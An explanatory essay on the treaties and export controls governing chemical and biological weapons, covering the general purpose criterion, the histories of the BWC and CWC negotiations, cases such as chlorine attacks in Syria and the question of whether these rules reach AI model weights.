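# What Chemical and Biological Non-Proliferation Rules Control, and Whether They Reach AI

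## The treaties and export controls, and what each of them does

Chemical weapons injure or kill through the toxic effects of chemicals. Biological weapons do so through disease-causing organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, or through toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. International law has restricted both since 1925 and now forbids almost every country from making, keeping or using them. But the chemicals, microbes, equipment and know-how behind these weapons also have ordinary uses in industry, farming and medicine. Officials call them dual-use items, and any rule about them must specify which ones it covers and when.

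Five instruments carry most of the load: three treaties, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, and a resolution of the United Nations Security Council.

| Instrument | Year | Members | What it forbids or requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | 147 states | Forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war | Nobody under the Protocol itself; the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use |
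| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1972, in force 1975 | 189 or 190 states | Forbids members to develop, make, acquire, keep or transfer biological and toxin weapons; requires them to destroy any they have | No inspectors; members consult each other or complain to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | 1993, in force 1997 | 193 states | Forbids the same things for chemical weapons, and their use; requires destruction, and declarations about certain chemicals and plants | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), through declarations and on-site inspections |
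| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 states and the European Union | Participants agree to license exports of listed dual-use items, and of unlisted ones in suspicious cases | Each participant's own licensing and customs officials |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Binds all UN members | Requires national laws and export controls that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups | A committee of the Security Council, which reviews national reports |

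Membership counts vary slightly by source. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, lists 146 parties to the Protocol on 1 April 2025, and Zanders's website, The Trench, lists 147 by June. For the BWC, the UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists 189 members on its *Biological Weapons Convention* page. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Biological weapons and health security threats*, puts the total at 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

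### From a ban on use to a ban on the weapons

The Geneva Protocol covers only use, so a member could develop, produce and stockpile poison gas without breaking it. Zanders reads the Protocol as a contract that binds the parties "as between themselves", so if one party uses the weapons, the other may use them in return. The Protocol also did not protect anyone outside the contract, such as a state that had not joined, a colony or an insurgent group. Several governments stated this in formal reservations when they ratified. In practice the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use the weapons first, at least against another member.

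The Geneva Protocol banned only use, partly because of arguments made at the League of Nations a few years earlier, which Zanders recounts. In 1920 the League's military advisers thought a ban on laboratory research was out of the question, and doubted that limits on peacetime production would prevent use in war. The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could stop the use of poison gas without stopping its manufacture, and that this would be harder than with guns because of the chemicals involved, many of which were commercial goods. This is the dual-use problem, and the Protocol avoided it by not restricting manufacture.

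Under both later conventions, each state promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire or keep the weapons. A member therefore may not retaliate with these weapons even if an enemy violates the treaty, and Zanders notes that most states have withdrawn their old reservations to the Protocol to avoid contradicting the newer treaties. The BWC, the earlier of the two, was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to UNODA. The CWC explicitly bans use, but the BWC's operative articles do not mention it. Poli (2022), in *Chemical and Biological Weapons' Disarmament*, treats the BWC's ban on use as implicit, since the BWC reaffirms the Protocol and a state that may not possess a weapon can hardly use it lawfully.

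UN investigators looking into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88 found that precursors (chemicals that take part in making a toxic chemical), equipment and materials had come from several Western countries. In response, fifteen participants set up the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their export rules. The group has grown since, and it added biological items in 1991, but *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) still describes it as an informal body that decides by consensus. Its guidelines have legal force only where a government writes them into national law. By contrast, the UN Security Council can bind states that never agreed to a text, and its Resolution 1540 places duties on all states, including those outside the conventions, according to a summary by NTI, an American non-profit that tracks these weapons.

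### Disarmament, non-proliferation and export control

Disarmament means that those who have a weapon give it up and destroy it. Non-proliferation means keeping a weapon from spreading to those who lack it. Export control serves non-proliferation by requiring exporters to get a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge leave the country. The government can refuse the licence if the buyer or the stated use looks suspicious. Rules against using a weapon are separate from all three. Poli places them in the law of war, where the objection to these weapons is that they cause unnecessary suffering, whereas disarmament law is meant to lower the risk of war by reducing the number of weapons.

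The chemical and biological rules work differently from the nuclear ones. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) documents the meetings they have held as a group since 2009 to discuss confidence building and disarmament.

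Neither the BWC nor the CWC has a class of members that may keep the weapons it bans. A state that joined the CWC with a stockpile had to declare it and destroy it, and SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* records that the OPCW completed the disarmament of all declared stockpiles in 2023. That does not cover undeclared weapons. Syria declared a programme after joining in 2013, but OPCW investigators later established that it had gone on using chemical weapons.

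In both treaties, non-proliferation is one duty within a general ban. Article I of the BWC bans having biological weapons, and Article II requires members to destroy them, or turn the material to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. Article III forbids members to transfer the weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" or to help anyone make them. Article I of the CWC contains all the matching duties for chemical weapons.

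An official therefore has to ask different questions under the two conventions than under the nuclear treaty. The nuclear treaty's rules depend heavily on who the holder is, so France may have a warhead and Brazil may not. Under the two conventions, legality depends almost entirely on purpose, and the holder's nationality is irrelevant. Either country may lawfully keep a dangerous virus in a vaccine laboratory, but neither may keep one in a weapons programme.

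### Prohibition, inspection and licensing

The five instruments control things in three layers, which work by different methods and catch different items.

The ban on weapons is the broadest of these controls. Both conventions define a weapon mainly by its purpose. A toxic chemical, biological agent or toxin counts as a weapon unless its holder keeps it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Because it doesn't depend on a list, it also covers substances that nobody has invented yet.

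Inspectors need lists to know which plants to visit. The CWC has three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, and members must declare activities involving those chemicals. The BWC has no equivalent. Its members exchange information on laboratories, national programmes and disease outbreaks, which Poli describes as a political commitment rather than a legal duty. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits, but the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft. There was also a technical worry that even a small illegal stock of microbes could matter, because microbes multiply. Inspection regimes usually aim to catch violations large enough to matter militarily, which works best for weapons that take a long time to build.

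A state's only remaining option is to complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia used this procedure in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down the investigation it wanted. Earlier that year, Poli had written that no state had ever used the procedure.

Countries license exports under their own laws. For biological items, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) traces this licensing to the non-transfer duty in Article III of the BWC, which Resolution 1540 reinforces and the Australia Group's lists set out in practical detail. The group keeps five lists, covering precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Participants also apply catch-all controls, which require a licence for an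 unlisted item when the exporter knows, or hears from the government, that it may be used in a weapons programme.

This layer is the most contested politically. Both conventions promise members access to peaceful trade and science, and many developing states see a closed group of exporters as an obstacle to it. Brockmann points to three resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology that China has brought to the UN General Assembly. The group's guidelines commit participants not to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons. But a great deal of ordinary equipment could contribute, which leaves much open to dispute.

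The treaties and export controls overlap only in part. A laboratory may lawfully hold a small amount of a nerve agent for research on protection, but treaty inspectors will scrutinise it. A fermenter of a certain size may need an export licence even though no treaty inspector will look at it.

### Chlorine, layer by layer

Chlorine shows how differently the layers can treat the same chemical. It disinfects drinking water and is used to make plastics, but it was also a weapon in the First World War. The world makes and uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, which Zanders wrote after an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018.

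Chlorine is on none of the three Schedules, so a company that makes it has no duty to declare it as a scheduled chemical. Zanders gives two reasons for its absence. The treaty's negotiators did not believe anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again, and it is traded in volumes too large for any inspection system to handle.

Export licensing works in nearly the same way. Chlorine is not on the Australia Group's list of precursors, so a routine shipment to a foreign waterworks needs no licence under the group's rules. If the exporter learns that the waterworks is a front for a weapons programme, the catch-all applies and the same shipment needs a licence.

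Whether the CWC prohibits a toxic chemical depends on its intended purpose. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Chlorine meets this definition, but it is not a weapon when a water plant uses it for a permitted purpose. It becomes one if someone intends to hurt people with it, even if the gas itself is unchanged.

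In its fifth report, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 (OPCW, 2026). The cylinder struck near the ventilation openings of a cave system, about 300 metres from a hospital, and ruptured, releasing chlorine that injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, but the team had substantial evidence in 53 witness statements, data on 13 samples, and more than 15,600 files. It found no concrete evidence to support the denials of Syria's former government. In a correction issued on 31 March, the OPCW (2026) added that industrial gas cylinders are "intended for multiple uses".

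Zanders observes that Russia tends to stress the Schedules over the general purpose criterion, and that this shapes its position on chlorine. The treaty's text gives that reading little support, since the annex containing the Schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical's absence from the Schedules affects where inspectors go but has no bearing on whether an attack with it was lawful.

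### Where AI models would sit

For each layer, then, the question is which objects, activities and kinds of knowledge fall inside it. AI models make this harder. Smith and colleagues note that advances in AI have improved gene sequencing and synthesis, with benefits for vaccine discovery, and that others could turn the same improvements towards transmissible biological agents. (Governments also discuss AI as a means of *enforcing* the rules. In 2025 the United States invited other countries to join an AI verification initiative for the BWC. Whether the rules cover AI models is a separate matter.)

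The prohibition can cover chlorine, depending on its purpose, because chlorine is a toxic chemical. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with suitable computers can run. It is neither toxic nor infectious, it is on no Schedule, and inspections that count drums and reactors would not cover it. Two existing rules might still apply. Both conventions forbid members to help others acquire the weapons, and that help might take the form of software. Export licensing already covers some software and technology related to listed equipment.

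Whether a rule covers downloading an AI model depends partly on how it defines "export". For the CWC's trade rules, a definition reproduced by the World Trade Organization limits exports to the "physical movement of scheduled chemicals" between countries, and downloading a file moves no chemicals. The Australia Group's guidelines cover "tangible and intangible transfers", which include downloads, but the model must also count as controlled software or technology, and that depends on what the lists name.

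## A weapon defined by what it is for

Both conventions contain the general purpose criterion, but they word it differently, and the differences matter when someone has to apply it to a particular stock of chemicals or microbes.

Article I of the BWC both defines biological weapons and bans them. Members may not make or keep biological agents or toxins if their type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine, for example, is prophylactic because it prevents disease.

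The CWC spreads the same idea over several paragraphs. In the OPCW's published text, Article II(1) counts toxic chemicals and precursors as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if their "types and quantities" are "consistent with such purposes". Article II(2) defines toxic chemicals, and Article II(9) lists the purposes that are not prohibited.

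An official can apply either text as a series of questions.

| Question | BWC, Article I | CWC, Article II |
|---|---|---|
| Is the substance covered? | Yes, if it is a microbe, another biological agent or a toxin | Yes, if it can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, or if it is a precursor of such a chemical |
| For what purpose does someone hold it? | Disease prevention, protection or another peaceful purpose is lawful | Peaceful uses, protection, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement are lawful |
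| Do type and quantity fit that purpose? | They must have a peaceful "justification" | They must be "consistent" with the permitted purpose |

A stock is lawful only if it passes all three tests, of purpose, type and quantity. A pesticide company that holds a hundred times more of an ingredient than it could ever sell fails the quantity test, whatever its managers intend. A spoonful of poison is a weapon if its owner means to use it as one, even though a research laboratory might hold as much. Type alone can settle some cases, since a waterworks has no use for a nerve agent in any amount.

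### Where the two wordings differ

The word "intended" appears in the CWC's definition but not in the BWC's rule on agents and toxins, which depends on whether a peaceful justification exists. The BWC's rule still prohibits a government from keeping a small sample for a future weapons programme. Another laboratory might be able to justify a sample of that size, but the government's own sample has no peaceful justification. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding) accordingly treats the BWC's definition as based on intent, and *Interconnectivity of CBW Regimes in Light of Advances of Science and Technology* (Bertha, 2023) finds the general purpose criterion in both treaties.

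The CWC explicitly combines a test of intent with a condition on types and quantities. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), explains that the condition is an objective element meant to prevent abuse of the test of intent. Without it, a government could stockpile nerve agent and claim that it was all for research.

The treaties also differ in how they describe permitted purposes. Bertha notes that the BWC does not explain its phrase for them. The CWC names four groups. The broadest covers industrial, agricultural, medical, research and other peaceful uses. Another covers protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks. A third, law enforcement, includes riot control and has caused the most argument.

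The remaining group is military uses that do not depend on toxicity. It is less of a loophole than it may appear, because armies use many chemicals for other reasons. Some missile fuels, for example, are poisonous, but armies use them for thrust. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, records that negotiators had provisionally agreed by 1979 to leave missile fuel, torpedo fuel and smoke agents outside the ban.

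Both treaties define the hardware they cover by its design. The CWC covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm through a chemical's toxicity, along with equipment specifically designed for use with them. The BWC covers weapons and delivery equipment designed to use agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Under the CWC, chemicals and hardware count as weapons "together or separately", so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon on its own. A crop sprayer is not a chemical weapon, because it was designed for farming, but the liquid inside it could be.

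### Why not a list, or a toxicity limit?

Diplomats first considered alternatives to defining a weapon by its purpose. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee on chemical warfare tried to find a dividing line among the gases themselves. According to its conclusions, reproduced in The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the subcommittee thought it impossible to restrict the manufacture of several war gases because they had growing peacetime uses. It also rejected limits based on the kind of gas or its effects on people. The only limit it considered practicable was a ban on using gas against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The conference overruled its experts and wrote a general ban on use into a treaty that then failed.

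In May 1932, a committee of fourteen states at the League of Nations' disarmament conference in Geneva found a better approach. It wrote in its *Report to the General Commission* (1932) that chemicals become means of warfare only through the use people make of them in war. The committee defined the substances by their harmful effects on living creatures, rather than listing them by chemical composition, because the definition had to cover those "which might be discovered subsequently". It included natural poisons such as curare and snake venom.

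The committee also refused to grade gases by how harmful they were. Sorting them would take a long time, and the results would need constant revision. It would also be hard to establish which gas an army had released on the battlefield, so a state that had used only a permitted gas might be wrongly accused, in good faith, of using a banned one.

Explosives were an early hard case for the committee because they release carbon monoxide and other poisonous fumes when they go off. The committee left them outside the definition unless somebody had designed or used them to produce the fumes. The definition could therefore cover one shell and not another that released the same gas, depending on what each was meant to do.

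The Soviet delegation complained that all this concerned use in wartime, when the important thing was to prohibit preparations in peacetime. The complaint was reasonable, because the Geneva Protocol already banned use. Still, Zanders, in slides on The Trench (2015), traces the foundations of the general purpose criterion to this report. According to The Trench, the first complete version of the criterion came in the draft disarmament treaty before the same conference, which met until 1934.

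The BWC adopted the purpose test in 1972. A chemical weapons treaty took another twenty years, partly because armies valued chemical weapons more than biological ones, and negotiators again considered alternatives to the test. Several Western governments doubted that anyone could verify a complete ban without interfering in the whole civilian chemical industry, so they preferred to start with a partial treaty covering only what inspectors could check, such as the most toxic agents.

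Japan's draft convention, one of four under consideration by August 1976, sought a complete ban in stages. According to Bernauer, it offered two options. One was a general ban that temporarily exempted certain chemicals. The other added a list of chemicals that no state could exempt. Later negotiations would shorten the list of exemptions or lengthen the list of compulsory bans.

Many delegations disliked a partial ban because they expected governments to move their weapons work into whatever the treaty left out, or to put off the complete ban forever. Binary weapons, for example, keep two chemicals apart until the weapon is in flight, when they mix and form the poison. At least one of the two is not among the most toxic chemicals, so a treaty limited to "super-toxic" agents might not cover it. Poland argued that a partial treaty would be useless if its first stage left out binary weapons.

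West Germany proposed a score that would combine toxicity with other military properties, such as how easily a chemical evaporates and whether it survives an explosion. Delegations did not agree on it. In August 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint report that backed a comprehensive ban, with a chemical's purpose as the main test and toxicity as a supplement.

Even then, toxicity figures stayed in the draft for another decade. The 1989 version sorted chemicals into "super-toxic lethal", "other lethal" and "other harmful" groups by the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. Laboratories had produced the published figures by different methods, so the delegations had to agree on standard procedures in 1982. It was still unclear whether the "super-toxic lethal" group would include mustard gas (sulphur mustard), a notorious weapon of the First World War, and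 Bernauer reports that the limits might have to change to cover it. The "other harmful" group posed a harder problem because it included chemicals that normally disable people without killing them, and the lethal dose is a poor guide to their effects.

Negotiators lost interest in perfecting these categories as work on the lists of chemicals advanced. A later draft from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, refers simply to "toxic chemicals and their precursors", as the final text does.

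The lists solved a problem that had held up the talks since the 1970s. If a single definition determined both what was banned and where inspectors went, every widening of the ban meant more intrusion into industry. Once negotiators used the lists to guide inspections and a separate definition to set the ban, the ban could cover any chemical, including those that inspectors would never count. The lists could be fairly short, and governments could update them without amending the definition. For binary weapons, Bernauer thought that future precursors might be less toxic or be common commercial chemicals, and that the general purpose criterion would then apply "in the last resort".

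A minimum quantity would have had much the same weakness as a toxicity limit. The Harvard Sussex Program, an arms control research programme directed by Julian Perry Robinson and Matthew Meselson, proposed a treaty to make individuals criminally liable for work on chemical and biological weapons. The draft in the programme's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) defines both kinds of weapon by the general purpose criterion and sets no minimum scale for an offence. The programme's later *Commentary to the Draft Convention* explains that a threshold would create a "safe harbor" for anyone who deliberately stayed just below it.

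### Chlorine at a waterworks and in a war

Suppose a waterworks has forty cylinders of chlorine. The purpose is peaceful and chlorine is a standard disinfectant, so an official only has to check the quantity, which they could do by comparing deliveries with the volume of water the plant treats. If the figures roughly match, the stock is lawful.

If an air force takes one of the cylinders intending to drop it on a town, the chlorine immediately becomes a chemical weapon, because the CWC bans acquiring and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them. The quantity is small by industrial standards, but that doesn't matter once the purpose is to hurt people.

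The steel cylinder probably isn't a munition "specifically designed" to cause harm, because its manufacturer designed it to carry industrial gas. The chlorine inside counts as a chemical weapon either way. If a military workshop fits the cylinder with fins so that it falls nose first, the modified device may count as well.

OPCW investigators concluded that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita in Syria. The attack itself was strong evidence that the chlorine was meant as a weapon and not for disinfecting water. It was harder to establish that the event had happened as witnesses described and who was responsible.

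Some cases are less clear. If artillery hits a waterworks and bursts a chlorine tank, the gas may injure just as many people, but the attackers never possessed the chlorine and may have been aiming at soldiers on the roof. The sensible test is whether they fired in order to release the gas, which is close to the distinction the 1932 committee drew for explosives.

The allegations against Sudan show how much depends on evidence. In May 2025 the United States government announced that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its civil war. Press investigations pointed to chlorine, and the allegations continued into 2026. Sudan's government denies them. A country at war still needs chlorine to treat its water, so import records would not prove by themselves that it had used chemical weapons. To apply the criterion, investigators would have to show that somebody diverted the gas to military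 units or released it as a weapon. If they could, whoever diverted it could not use the importer's order for waterworks as a defence.

### A clinic's supply of a lethal toxin

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known. Doctors also inject tiny amounts of it to relax muscles, either to treat illnesses or to smooth wrinkles. Because it is a toxin, it falls under both conventions.

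A clinic with a few vials meets the test easily. The toxin is a covered substance under the BWC and a toxic chemical under the CWC, but treating patients is a permitted purpose. The type is also consistent with that purpose because the vials contain a licensed medicine. An official could judge the quantity by the number of patients and how long the vials keep. The answer would change if the clinic held bulk toxin but had no means of turning it into medicine and no patients to give it to. The owner would then need a good explanation, such as a contract to supply other hospitals.

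A substance's lethality does not determine whether it counts as a chemical weapon. *Transdisciplinary developments in science and technology present new opportunities and challenges*, an OPCW poster by Hotchkiss and Clapham, notes that many toxins are at least as toxic as traditional nerve agents. Yet only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are on the CWC's Schedules, which impose extra limits. Botulinum toxin is not listed, so the clinic avoids those limits, but the general purpose criterion still applies to the toxin in full.

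If a doctor takes one vial home to poison a relative, the vial becomes a chemical weapon on a literal reading, because murder is not a peaceful purpose. American prosecutors applied that reading in *Bond v. United States*, charging a woman under the federal law that implements the CWC and copies its definition. She had put toxic chemicals on the car door, letterbox and door handle of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on one thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover such an ordinary local crime.

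The Harvard Sussex draft would also have left the prosecuting country to judge whether an offence is trivial, according to its *Commentary to the Draft Convention*. That seems better than a fixed minimum, because a serious plot may involve only a tiny amount in its early stages.

### Hidden intent, fast production and incomplete laws

Critics of the criterion point out that legality depends on why someone holds a substance, but outsiders can observe only tanks, freezers and paperwork. If those look the same in a vaccine plant and a weapons plant, outsiders cannot tell which one is breaking the rule. Bijl and colleagues support the BWC's definition but accept much of this criticism. They call the difficulty of proving malicious intent, and the resulting lack of verification, the treaty's critical weakness.

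The weak step in the argument is the assumption that the evidence will look the same. Courts often infer intent from conduct. A Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for supplying Iraq in the 1980s with chemicals he knew it would use to make weapons. He was not charged with breaching the CWC, which did not exist at the time, but prosecutors had the same problem of showing what a trader knew about the real purpose of the goods. Munitions, false customers and secret military units can all provide evidence of purpose, and the type and quantity of chemicals can be established without a confession.

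But that conviction came long after the gas attacks, and a treaty is supposed to prevent such attacks. Bijl and colleagues propose assessing biological facilities on four observable indicators: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Assessors would place each indicator in one of four tiers and could average the results. A facility in the fourth tier might face a formal investigation without anyone having to accuse its government of making weapons.

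This could help with laboratories that are careless or unusually secretive, but it is much less convincing as a test of intent. Suppose a weapons laboratory has excellent safety committees and careful records, so it scores 1 for both oversight and negligence. It also hides some of its work and holds dangerous agents without good reason, so it scores 3 on the other two indicators. The average is 2, a tier the proposal describes as probably peaceful research with uneven safety practices. An honest laboratory with little money could easily score worse. According to the proposal itself, combining accidents with deliberate violations can blur the line between them, and the BWC has no trained auditors to do the scoring.

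Any such system would still need information about activity outside the declared buildings. Robinson, in a SIPRI book on the chemical negotiations, argued that national intelligence services and international verification needed to work together. But governments may distrust each other's intelligence, particularly when they cannot examine the sources.

Another objection is that quantity is becoming a less reliable sign of a weapons programme. A large stock is good evidence only if a programme needs one and building it takes long enough for somebody to notice, and both assumptions are becoming weaker. Bertha describes microreactors, small devices for continuous chemical production that could make tons of material a year if a plant ran many in parallel. In biotechnology, smaller plants and disposable equipment could allow a faster switch from permitted to prohibited work. A government might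 therefore be able to produce a weapon quickly while storing almost nothing.

This argument against the definition is limited, because neither convention treats a small quantity as proof of innocence. The purpose must still be lawful, and the bans on developing and producing the weapons apply before any stockpile exists. Fast production makes the quantity test less useful for catching violators, but it does not make their conduct legal.

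It does reduce the warning other countries would get. Sweden raised a version of this problem during the chemical talks, pointing out that a state could train and organise for chemical warfare, withdraw from the treaty and then acquire the weapons rapidly. Bernauer records Sweden's proposal to ban preparations for use, and the objection that these would be hard to tell apart from defence because soldiers need protective suits both to use gas and to defend against it. The final CWC forbids "any military preparations to use chemical weapons". But a plant with spare capacity and legitimate customers is not a military preparation, and no definition of a weapon can do much about it.

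The last objection critics raise is that many countries' laws cover only the chemicals listed in the Schedules. The conventions bind governments, and a prosecutor usually needs a domestic statute to charge a person. If that statute covers only the listed chemicals, someone who stockpiles an unlisted poison may commit no chemical weapons offence.

Laws of that form do have this gap, but the criterion is not at fault, and a legislature can close the gap by copying a few more lines of the treaty. India did so in a law that mostly took effect in July 2005 (the text is on Indian Kanoon, a legal database). Kiribati's Act, in the PacLII collection of Pacific island laws, uses the same test. Botswana went slightly further. Its definition, in Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)*, permits law enforcement purposes only "within the State" and omits the CWC's exception for military uses that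 do not rely on toxicity. Three statutes are too few to show how common the gap is, but they do show that both small and large countries can enact the purpose test.

The biological rules have another weakness. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* notes that both conventions require members to prohibit the banned activities on their territory, but only the CWC explicitly requires criminal penalties, including for their own nationals' conduct abroad. Ordinary criminal law can fill part of the gap, since poisoning people is a crime everywhere, but it helps less when the police find a suspicious stock before anyone has been hurt and cannot link it to a particular victim or plan.

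## Germs, toxins and the limits of the biological ban

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 extended an older ban on poison gas to "bacteriological methods of warfare". Read literally, that phrase covers fighting with bacteria, but not obviously with viruses, such as the one that causes smallpox, or the fungi that ruin crops. Article I of the 1972 BWC applies to "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". Governments had moved from banning a method of warfare to banning a set of things, and had added poisons that are not alive.

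The diplomats of 1925 had seen little modern germ warfare. During the First World War, German agents used anthrax to infect livestock, including horses, mules and, in Norway, reindeer, in five neutral countries that were shipping animals to the Allies. In *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, Lele (2025) judges that the campaign achieved little and writes that most countries afterwards thought biological weapons fairly useless compared with gas.

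Negotiators at the League of Nations' disarmament conference in the 1930s tried to go further by leaving the usual right of retaliation out of the promise not to wage bacterial warfare, according to a United Nations history of the BWC. Under that promise, a state attacked with germs could not have responded in kind. The conference never produced a treaty, and governments formally ended it in 1937.

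### Separating germs from gas

After 1945, disarmament plans usually treated chemical and biological weapons together, along with nuclear and conventional ones. Britain proposed, as UNODA summarises it, to concentrate on biological weapons first and leave chemical weapons for separate talks. On 6 August 1968 the British minister Frederick Mulley made the case in Geneva, and the British delegation submitted a paper that CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* lists as a "Working Paper on Microbiological Warfare". The term "microbiological" was already broader than "bacteriological".

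According to Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, ministers thought they were more likely to make progress if they treated chemical and biological weapons separately, and that the consequences of biological warfare made a ban on it more urgent. Lord Brockway, who questioned the government about this, attributed the Soviet Union's reluctance to China's absence from the talks, but Soviet diplomats also objected that a separate treaty would delay action on chemical weapons. That was a reasonable worry, since the chemical treaty was not ready until 1993.

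Britain followed up with a draft convention in July 1969. It would have banned the use of biological agents as well as their production and possession, according to the government's statement in Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*. NTI notes that the draft already had the "types and quantities" test that later went into Article I. The draft also prohibited research aimed at producing the banned agents. The final convention dropped the explicit bans on use and research.

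Meanwhile the United States was reviewing its own arsenal. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers. The biologist Matthew Meselson had given Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and were of limited use. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted American work on them to defence.

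This left the question of toxins. Botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium, but it acts like a chemical weapon because it poisons its victims, who cannot pass it on. If toxins counted as chemicals, the army could keep them. Michael Guhin, who worked for Kissinger, set out the options in a December 1969 memorandum. The small stockpile contained 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of a toxin meant to incapacitate, and very small research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only the incapacitating toxin deserved further research.

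In February 1970 Nixon also gave up toxins, whether made by organisms or by chemical synthesis. Including both mattered because a ban that depended on the production method would have let a government keep the same poison by making it another way. Britain then added toxins to its draft, and on 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts that covered them.

In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had violated Nixon's order renouncing such weapons by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins.

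### Why toxins fall under both conventions

The BWC covers toxins by name, and the CWC covers them because they meet its definition of a toxic chemical, which applies regardless of a chemical's origin. Pearson (2001), in *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference*, describes the two treaties as overlapping bands along a spectrum that runs from weapons that poison people to weapons that infect them. Only the CWC covers the nerve agents and mustard gas at the chemical end, and only the BWC covers the living bacteria and viruses at the biological end. Toxins are in the middle, under both treaties.

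The CWC's Schedules list two toxins, ricin (from castor beans) and saxitoxin (which builds up in some shellfish). A government that makes either of them for research may have to declare the work and admit OPCW inspectors.

The overlap matters when a state belongs to only one of the treaties. North Korea has joined the BWC but not the CWC, so only the BWC forbids it to stockpile ricin as a weapon. The BWC also lacks the CWC's exception for law enforcement, so a police force that wanted to use a toxin to subdue people would have to explain how that counted as a peaceful purpose.

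### What Article I leaves out

Article I does not define a microbial or other biological agent. This helps because a definition written in 1972 would probably have missed something scientists have discovered since. But it leaves members to argue over whether a particular living thing is an agent.

Cuba accused the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from an aircraft in 1996. At the meetings that followed, BWC members disagreed about whether insects could be biological weapons. Bijl and colleagues record that Denmark and the Netherlands thought the treaty did not cover them. An insect that carries a disease is an easier case, since the microbe is plainly an agent and the insect is a means of delivery. But *Thrips palmi* does much of its damage by feeding on plants, so under the Danish and Dutch reading, a state could breed such insects in large numbers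 without breaking the treaty.

Article I does not mention use either, which rarely matters because a state has to acquire a weapon before using it. It could matter if an army shelled another country's laboratory to release the germs inside, since the attackers would never have possessed them. In 1996, Iran proposed an amendment to mention use explicitly. Members did not adopt it, but agreed on a statement that use for non-peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I".

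The omission of research is more troublesome. Members may not "develop" biological weapons, but the treaty does not explain where research ends and development begins. Its rules on possession narrow this gap, because most experiments require someone to hold the organism, and the holder must be able to justify the type and quantity. A scientist who grows a dangerous virus to make it a better weapon has no such justification, whether or not the work counts as research.

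A team could design a pathogen on paper, or calculate how a cloud of it would drift over a city, without acquiring or keeping anything that Article I lists. If the team belonged to a weapons programme, a prosecutor could argue that its design already counted as development, but the argument would be much weaker if the team had only published its calculations. In 1996 members appealed to scientists to support only work with a peaceful justification, but this appeal does not prohibit anything.

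### How additional understandings filled the gaps

Members meet about every five years to review the convention. If everyone agrees, they end the meeting by publishing a declaration that goes through the treaty article by article. Its statements about how to read the text are called additional understandings. Pearson stresses that they do not change anyone's obligations. They still matter when interpreting the treaty, because the general law of treaties requires a reader to take account of what the parties later agreed the words mean.

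| Review conference | What members agreed about Article I |
|---|---|
| 1980 | It is broad enough to cover recent science and technology |
| 1986 | It covers artificially created agents and toxins, including synthetic versions of natural toxins |
| 1991 | It also covers agents and toxins that someone has altered |
| 1996 | It covers the components of agents and toxins, and applications of genome studies; use is effectively a violation |
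| 2011 | It covers all of these, whether they affect humans, animals or plants, and applies to every relevant field of science |

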